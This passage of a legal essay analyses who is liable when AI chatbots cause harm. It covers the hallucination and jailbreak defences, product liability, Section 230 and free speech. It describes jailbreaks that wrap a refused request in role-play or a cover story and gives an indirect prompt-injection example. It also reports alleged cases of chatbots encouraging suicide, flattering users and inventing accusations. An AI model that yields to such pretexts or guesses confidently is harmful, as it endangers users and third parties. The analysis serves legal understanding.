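# Hallucination and Jailbreak as Defences: Who Is Liable When an AI Model Causes Harm

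## Hallucinations, jailbreaks and the parts of a tort claim

Someone injured by the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model may sue for compensation. The defendant is usually the developer, the company that built the model and set its default behaviour. The injured person may also sue a deployer, a business that offers the model inside its own product, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website. The user is the person who writes the prompts, and is sometimes the victim. Anyone else harmed by the output is a third party.

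Developers have two main answers to such a claim. One is that the output was a hallucination, a kind of false statement that nobody yet knows how to prevent entirely. The other is that the user induced the output with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account controls that a developer uses to try to prevent harmful output.

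If a court accepts the hallucination defence in full, nobody is at fault and the victim bears the loss. The jailbreak defence shifts the blame to the user. A user who is also the victim then recovers less money, or none. A third-party victim can still sue the user, but few individuals can pay a large award, so she may win and collect little.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is false or invented output that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as overconfident, plausible falsehoods. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

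A spelling mistake is an error but not a hallucination, and a reply of "I don't know" is neither. Kalai and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is intrinsic, and anyone can catch it by looking at the word. A wrong medicine dose is extrinsic, and the user cannot detect it without a second source. Extrinsic hallucinations are therefore more dangerous and more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

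Some writers define hallucination more broadly. One common alternative, which Kalai and colleagues mention, covers any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt, so a lucky guess would also count. The US Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) applies the term to any inaccurate or misleading output, whatever its cause. Its example, a chatbot citing a nonexistent biomedical article on tick ecology, also fits the narrow definition. The breadth of the term matters in litigation because a defendant gains if the court regards a bad output as a known limit of the technology rather than the result of someone's choice.

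### Jailbreak

A jailbreak is deliberate prompting to obtain output that the developer designed the model's safeguards to block. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, defines this formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, such as wrapping the request in a role-play, and submits the disguised prompt *T*(*P*). The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of *P*. The test compares the response with *P* rather than *T*(*P*) because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

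On this definition, a user who lies to a model has not necessarily jailbroken it, because the lie bypasses nothing if the model would have answered the plain question anyway. The user's purpose also matters, and a chat transcript is only indirect evidence of purpose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that there is no standardised definition of a valid jailbreak, so courts have no agreed technical test to borrow.

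Indirect prompt injection, as security researchers call it, is a different problem, in which an outsider plants hidden instructions for the model. For example, an attacker hides a command in a web page, the user asks the model to summarise the page, and the model carries out the command. The user wrote nothing improper and may be the victim. Official terminology has not always clearly separated such attacks from jailbreaks. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticised the US standards agency NIST for classifying jailbreaking as direct prompt injection in an earlier report. NIST (2025) has since published a new edition of its taxonomy, which, according to an OECD summary, lists "misuse violations" alongside direct and indirect prompt injection. For liability, the useful question is who wrote the words that produced the harmful output.

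### Harmful output that is neither

A chatbot's answer can be accurate and still dangerous. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they allege that ChatGPT gave their son explicit technical information about suicide methods. On this point they object that the information was available to him at all, not that it was false, so the unreliability of language models does not answer the allegation.

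Sycophancy, the term researchers use for flattery of a user's beliefs, comes from how models are trained. Developers commonly refine a model by having people rate its answers and then training it towards the answers they prefer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and counts this among the causes of hallucination. A model that confirms a user's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him is both sycophantic and hallucinating. A model that merely praises a reckless plan is sycophantic but not hallucinating, because praise is not a statement of fact. The user does not need to trick the model to get either response.

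Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation, so a model that refuses a request in the first message may grant it several hundred messages later. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, the parents of a 23-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide during a final conversation of about four hours. The law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the complaint, which also draws on months of earlier chats. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) associates the reported harms of chatbots especially with sustained, longer-term use. Some jailbreakers deliberately weaken a model's safeguards over many turns, but a person who has simply kept talking has not attempted a jailbreak, even if the model ends up giving the same response.

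### Three invented cases

In Case A, a woman with a fever asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller she may take in a day. The model outputs a made-up figure several times the safe limit and cites a leaflet that does not exist as its source. She takes that amount and suffers liver damage.

In Case B, a man wants to attack a stranger in her home. The model refuses his plain request for help. He then claims to be a security consultant testing a client's building, and the model helps him plan a way in. He breaks in and injures the woman, who has never used the model.

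In Case C, a distressed man asks a chatbot about methods of self-harm. The model refuses and gives him a helpline number. He replies that the questions are for a story, and the model answers them. He then harms himself.

Case A involves only a hallucination, and Case B only a jailbreak. Case C is harder to classify. It looks like a jailbreak because the man was refused, gave a reason, and then received what the safeguard had blocked. But real novelists ask such questions too, and any developer could expect people to use one sentence about a story as a pretext. He may also have meant to write a story when he typed the sentence.

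### Negligence and product liability

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which a court can order a remedy, usually money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, so the same facts can lead to different results in different states.

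Negligence is the tort of carelessness. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove each of its elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the plaintiff a certain level of care, as a motorist owes it to pedestrians.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell short of that level.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the injury. This has two halves. Actual cause means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Proximate cause means that the connection was direct enough for liability to be fair, which typically limits liability to injuries that the defendant could reasonably anticipate.
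- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered an injury that courts recognise. Bodily harm plainly qualifies, while courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

A negligence claim fails if the defendant defeats any one element. In Case A, the developer would focus on breach and argue that no reasonable precaution would have removed the false dose. In Case B, it would focus on proximate cause and argue that the attacker's deception and crime intervened between the model and the injury.

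Under strict product liability, a developer can be liable even if it took all reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was a commercial seller of the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) explains that the inquiry shifts from the maker's conduct to the product itself, so that the maker bears the cost of the injuries its defective product causes.

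The defect may be one of three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a production mistake that leaves an item short of the maker's own specifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*. A badly assembled car is a typical example. A design defect is a flaw in the plan for the whole product line that makes even correctly made items unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction.

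The manufacturing defect category fits language models poorly, because everyone who uses a given version has the same model and a false answer seldom means that one copy came out wrong. Plaintiffs therefore rely mainly on design and warning claims. In *Shamblin* the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible, such as one that ends a conversation about self-harm. They also argue that OpenAI failed to warn users about psychological dependency. They plead negligence on much the same facts, which protects them if the court rejects strict liability. It could do so, because courts have typically treated software as a service and not a product, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out.

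Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, has its own elements. A public figure in the United States must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A developer that calls a defamatory output a hallucination is therefore also claiming that nobody at the company knew the statement was false.

### Denials and affirmative defences

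A defendant can deny something the plaintiff must prove, such as breach, or raise an affirmative defence, which introduces a further fact that defeats or reduces the claim even if the plaintiff proves every element. In many states, affirmative defences include comparative fault, which divides the damages according to each person's share of the blame, and express assumption of risk, where the victim agreed beforehand to bear the danger. The Tennessee Courts' *Rule 8. General Rules of Pleading* lists both and requires a defendant to state the facts behind such a defence and, for comparative fault, to identify or describe any other wrongdoer.

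A developer's answer to a hallucination claim is mostly a denial that it was careless or that a safer design existed. The jailbreak answer can be a denial or an argument for reduced damages, and OpenAI's response in *Raine* contains both. In November 2025 the company pleaded that the teenager's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused the harm "in whole or in part", as TechSpot reported. OpenAI is arguing that the parents cannot prove causation if his conduct caused all of the harm, and that damages should be reduced if it caused only part. These are OpenAI's assertions, not findings. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

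The difference between the two forms matters in practice because a defendant generally has to prove its own affirmative defences. States disagree about which form applies to misuse, meaning a use that the maker neither intended nor could reasonably foresee.

### Pleading both answers

A developer that relies on hallucination argues that nobody chose the output, while one that relies on a jailbreak argues that the user did. Air Canada, a deployer, made an extreme version of the first argument when it claimed that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It lost (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). California has since passed AB 316, a statute aimed at "autonomy" defences of this sort, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

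The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, allow a party to state as many defences as it has, "regardless of consistency", so a defendant does not have to choose between them at the outset. The D.C. Courts' *Rule 8. General Rules of Pleading* uses the same wording.

Google has used both answers against the activist Robby Starbuck, who sued it in Delaware on 22 October 2025. He alleges that its chatbots invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. A company spokesperson told reporters that "hallucinations are a well-known issue for all LLMs" (large language models), and then that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading" (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). On 17 November 2025 Google asked the court to dismiss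 the case, arguing that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Its filing combined the two answers in the phrase "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" (quoted in Dataconomy, 2025, *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case*).

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied the motion on 24 July 2026. Starbuck had alleged that the chatbot admitted to a bias engineered against him, and Google asked the court to infer that manipulative inputs had produced the admission. Adams declined because a court must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour at that stage, and he did not decide what Starbuck had actually typed.

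Google's phrase is coherent. Suppose the model had first refused to answer the woman in Case A, and she had then told it to play a doctor who never declines a question. Her prompt would explain why the model gave a dose, but not why the dose was wrong, since she wanted the correct figure and had no way to choose a false one. A court could accept both descriptions and would still have to decide how much of the injury to attribute to each.

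A developer that argues both hallucination and jailbreak runs a risk, because each argument can supply evidence against the other. If hallucinations are a well-known issue, a reasonable developer would have foreseen false answers of this general kind, including false answers to users who press the model. And if the safeguards would have stopped the output without the user's trick, the developer had more control over it than the hallucination argument implies.

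## Whether a model's output can be sued over at all

Before a court considers hallucinations or jailbreaks, a developer can argue that the law does not allow the claim. It may argue that a chatbot is a service or a body of ideas, so product liability does not apply. It may invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for information someone else provided. Or it may rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

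Developers usually raise these objections in a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. A developer that defeats every claim this way never has to explain why its model gave the answer.

### Mushroom guides and flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book gave misleading information about the deadliest species, and lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not. He thought strict liability for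 words could deter people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule for books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed rejected it because he saw no workable line between "how to" books and other books that influence what people do.

Courts had already treated aeronautical charts differently. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a pilot flying with his father and son relied on a chart that showed a full instrument landing system at the airport in Martinsburg, West Virginia. The airport had only the beam for horizontal guidance, according to a case brief by LexPlug. The appeals court rejected the publisher's argument that it merely provided a service, because the company mass-produced its charts. A California court reached the same result in *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), where the chart omitted the highest land around a landing site.

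Sneed accepted the chart cases but distinguished them, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the mushroom guide is like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong in the same category as charts. That remark was not necessary to the decision, so it is not binding, but plaintiffs suing over a chatbot can cite it.

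The woman in Case A, who took a dose of painkiller that the chatbot had invented, would compare the chatbot to an aeronautical chart, since she asked for one figure and relied on it as a pilot relies on an altitude. The developer would cite a case on Sneed's list in which a nursing student treated herself with a remedy from a textbook, was injured and could not recover damages from the publisher. Neither comparison is exact. A developer supplies the same model to millions of people, as a chart publisher does, but the model composes each reply for one user. The *Saloomey* court contrasted mass-produced charts with data that a firm prepares for an individual client.

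The mushroom hunters' negligence claim also failed. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes, and therefore no duty to warn readers that it has not checked. A developer would have difficulty relying on this part of the ruling. Two British authors wrote the encyclopedia, and Putnam did not edit it, whereas no outside author wrote the false dose in Case A.

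### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product concerns the death of fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets users talk with fictional characters. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company.

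Garcia alleged that her son started using the app in April 2023, became addicted within a couple of months, and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would think if he could "come home right now". The chatbot replied "please do my sweet king", and he took his own life moments later.

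On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), did not classify the whole app as either a product or a service. Conway held that it is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, and not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included these:

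- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no mechanism for reporting problems.
- The company had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms, such as stuttering.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.

The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content, but Conway reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so the product claims survived. She relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed.

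The negligence claim did not depend on this classification. At the pleading stage, Conway found it enough that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argues that design choices are themselves expression and that nothing intangible should count as a product. His first point is stronger for some defects than for others. Whether an app checks ages does not depend on what its characters write, but a tendency to invent facts shows up only in the text. The woman in Case A would therefore need to identify a defect that led to the false figure, such as a training method that rewarded guessing or the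 lack of a check against a medical reference. The man in Case C has an easier task, because he can point to a safeguard that failed after one sentence about a story.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. On 15 July 2025 she refused to certify an immediate appeal (Rinkerman, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, 2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. So no court has found that the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

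In the coordinated California cases over suicides and delusions, OpenAI rejects the product label and describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A court in Hangzhou, China, has also classified AI output as a service. American courts disagree about whether social media, the closest comparison, is a product. A California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined the platforms' features individually to decide which resembled products.

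The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that OpenAI's description will decide the case if a court accepts it. That is true of strict product liability claims, but a negligence claim does not require a product.

### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". If one person defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook's owner, Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A service that helps write a harmful statement can therefore lose its protection even if a user started the statement.

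A developer that wants to use the statute against a claim over a prompted output has to establish four premises:

1. The developer provides an interactive computer service.
2. The lawsuit treats the developer as the publisher or speaker of the output.
3. Someone else provided the information in the output, either the user in the prompt or the authors of the training data.
4. The model merely processed that information, as a neutral tool that works the same way for everybody.

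The first premise is easy to establish because the statute covers online services broadly. Plaintiffs try to avoid the second by suing over design, such as a missing age check, rather than over particular words. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) suggests the product ruling in *Garcia* may help them do so.

The third premise is the hardest for a developer to defend. It is plausible when a user pastes in a false accusation and asks the model to correct the grammar. In Case B, the attacker supplied the criminal purpose and the story about being a security consultant, but the model supplied the plan for getting into the house. In Case A, the user supplied only a question. Developers may answer that a chatbot "remixes" what other people wrote in the training data. According to an article in the Daily Journal, this argument should fail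 when the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. Hallucinations often fit that description. The article also cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also rearrange words they have met before and are still liable when the result is defamatory.

Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output, as Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. His view is some evidence of the statute's purpose, but it does not bind a court. The fourth premise has support in cases about older technology. The lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts have extended the protection as far as they can, and that some have excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no such immunity,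 but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection.

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's reply to a user. Conway did not address the statute in *Garcia*. In *Starbuck*, the Delaware case over allegedly invented accusations, Judge Adams said the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents and left the "novel issues" for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

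The closest rulings concern advertisements, and their outcomes depended on who had composed the content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money to a penny-stock fraud advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool, Advantage+ Creative, to turn their input into new text and images. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs in that case complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had written them.

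Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, offers one reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 covers material that a model repeats word for word but not new material it generates. If other judges adopt that reading, a jailbreak will not help a developer much under Section 230. Seeborg attributed the wording to Meta even though the scammers had deliberately steered the tool towards fraud.

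But *Bouck* is a weak precedent. As the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, Seeborg assumed the allegations were true and made no factual findings. He then dismissed the case on other grounds on 11 June 2026. Meta had argued that if it helped to write the advertisements, the suit was really about false statements that induced people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars state-law suits of that kind. No similar bar would apply to the injured woman's suit in Case A.

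In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled, in a case about social media, that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. In *Section 230* (Masnick and Beadon), Masnick argues that this removes the statute's main benefit, which was ending unfounded cases as early as possible. A developer that would eventually win on Section 230 may now face more of the cost of litigation first, including demands for its internal safety records.

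### The First Amendment

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its users have a free-speech right to receive what the chatbot writes. The argument did not rely on the chatbot having any rights of its own. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the company to assert the users' right on their behalf, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against the seller's young male customers.

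The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared Character.AI with video games and social media, both of which have received First Amendment protection. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, but in Conway's view the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together do the same. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett suggested that a company makes an expressive choice when it programs an algorithm to remove posts with a certain viewpoint, but may not be making one when it leaves the decision to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

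Conway left open whether the output is speech and, if it is, whether the First Amendment would defeat the claims. The second question remains even if the output is speech, because speech is not exempt from tort law and people win defamation suits over it. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia argued that predictive text is not speech, and that even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output of the kind that led to her son's death. The case settled before Conway could return to either question.

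Free-speech advocates quickly objected. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Winter* gives that argument some support, since Sneed cited First Amendment values when he rejected the negligence claim against Putnam. Goldman thinks that strings of words are obviously speech and that a court could reasonably ask only who the speaker is. He also notes that Barrett's concurrence is not law, and that Conway did not discuss *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court relied on the First Amendment to reject claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive.

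In another Florida case, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 Florida State University shooting has since told a federal court that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A developer that relies on both free speech and Section 230 has to describe the same words in two ways. For Section 230, it must say that someone else provided them, but its free-speech claim is strongest if they are its own expression. Goldman suggests that this explains the emphasis on users' rights in *Garcia*, because the company can invoke a right to receive information without saying who published it. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that features which add to or modify what users write could lose both protections.

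The hallucination defence makes the free-speech argument even harder to sustain. Barrett asked whether a human being had made an expressive choice, and a developer that calls a false dose an accident nobody intended has largely conceded that no human did.

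## The argument that a hallucination is nobody's fault

If the woman in Case A gets past the objections about products, Section 230 and free speech, the developer has to answer for the false dose itself. It may argue that nobody was at fault, because a statistical process made up the figure, no known method entirely prevents this, and nobody at the company knew about the figure or wanted the model to produce it.

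The statistical process that produced the false dose also produces the model's correct answers, and people at the company set that process up. They decide which answers to reward in training, whether the model looks things up first, and how readily it responds that it has no answer.

Usually, nobody at the company knew about the particular error either. That can defeat a public figure's defamation claim, and OpenAI won a Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly on that ground in 2025. But negligence doesn't require knowledge of the particular error. A restaurant that stores fish carelessly is liable for serving a spoiled piece, even if it didn't know that piece was bad, because it knows that fish spoils. Developers likewise know that models invent facts, as Google's spokesperson told reporters when Robby Starbuck sued.

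The argument therefore depends on whether the developer could have prevented the error.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages of training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so a plaintiff suing that company could cite research by its own staff.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as the rules of spelling, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If someone's birthday appeared only once in the text, in an obituary, the model has little information from which to learn it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

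Behind this estimate is a more general lower bound on errors:

*e* ≥ 2*c* − *v* − *δ*

Here *e* is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and *c* is the model's error rate when researchers use it to sort valid statements from invalid ones. The term *v* is the ratio of valid answers to plausible wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state many false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

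In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should therefore guess. The researchers examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer that trains its model to do well on such tests is therefore training it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

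"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% confident has an expected score of −1 if it answers (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it does better to respond "I don't know".

A developer could reply that customers and investors look at the usual rankings, which it did not design. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests models, agrees that this kind of grading gives AI companies an incentive to have their models attempt every question. But an incentive only explains a company's choice, which the company still made.

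### What the inevitability results prove

Several researchers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. According to Kalai and colleagues, theorists have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Other errors occur when a user asks for something no computer can do in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

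Kalai and colleagues nevertheless say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Their lower bound allows a model to make no errors if *δ* is large, and post-training can change *δ*. They also describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers what it can using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

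Few people would pay for that system, so a developer can fairly restate its point as a claim that no known method removes every error from a model that answers as wide a range of questions as its users want. That is probably true, but it does not show that the developer was careful. The inevitability results show at most that the lowest error rate a developer could reach at a reasonable cost is greater than zero. To show that its model's error rate was unavoidable, the developer would have to show that the model it released had that lowest rate, and no theorem about language models in general can establish that.

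The theory also fits Case A poorly. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about frequently mentioned facts, such as Einstein's birthday. The maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is printed on every packet and on many websites, so a proof about facts that appear once in the training text does not explain why a model got it wrong.

### How much the rates differ

The best public evidence on *r* comes from AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis runs on many models. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects including health and law, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model answers in its own words. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains that the model cannot search the web because the test is meant to measure what it can recall and whether it recognises the limits of that knowledge.

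Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its incorrect answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have held back, not how often its responses are false. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, answers 150 wrongly and declines the other 150 has a rate of 150/300, or 50%, although only 15% of its responses were false. A less knowledgeable model that gets 200 right, answers 40 wrongly and declines 760 has a rate of 40/800, or 5%.

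Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models in November 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort are from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and the others are on the test's page. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

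| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can be both knowledgeable and relatively unlikely to guess. In late October it had the best overall score of any model on AA-Omniscience, which counts correct answers as well as false ones, although Google had released it only to selected users. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer, and a developer could object that nobody would want such a cautious product, but that objection does not apply to Gemini 4 Carbon.

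Individual companies have also cut their rates sharply. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Google's fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October and removed ones that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not prove that OpenAI's models then got worse.

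A court should not treat any of these figures as the chance that a chatbot will give a false painkiller dose. The questions are deliberately hard, and a chatbot in ordinary use can often search the web. An expert would have to ask the model in Case A about doses, with the same settings and tools that the woman had, to learn how often it gets them wrong. The published rates do show that developers working at about the same time, with similar technology, got very different results.

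### Reasonable care in Case A

In a negligence claim, the woman has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not. She could argue that the developer should have made the chatbot look up every dose in a medical reference, or check that a leaflet exists before citing it. She could also argue that the developer should have rewarded the model in training for admitting uncertainty about medicines. Kalai and colleagues report that search reduces hallucinations, but warn that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing. The lookup and the change in training would therefore work better together.

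Courts often decide whether someone should have taken a precaution by using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

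In an invented example, ten million people a year ask a chatbot about doses. One answer in 100,000 contains a dangerous figure, and one in ten people who receive one is injured. That makes ten injuries a year, and at $500,000 each the expected loss is $5 million. Looking up the dose for every answer, at one cent each, would cost $100,000 a year. Leaving out these checks would be careless even if they prevented only one injury in ten. With real figures, the cost of the precaution and the loss it prevents could be closer, especially if the precaution made the chatbot refuse many harmless questions.

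The developer might answer that its competitors did no better. Judge Learned Hand rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence.

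Arguing that prevention was impossible can also backfire. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence normally stops a plaintiff from using a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect. But a court may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. A developer that tells the jury nobody could have reduced the errors may therefore allow the plaintiff to introduce evidence that its next model made far fewer.

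### Safer designs and unavoidably unsafe products

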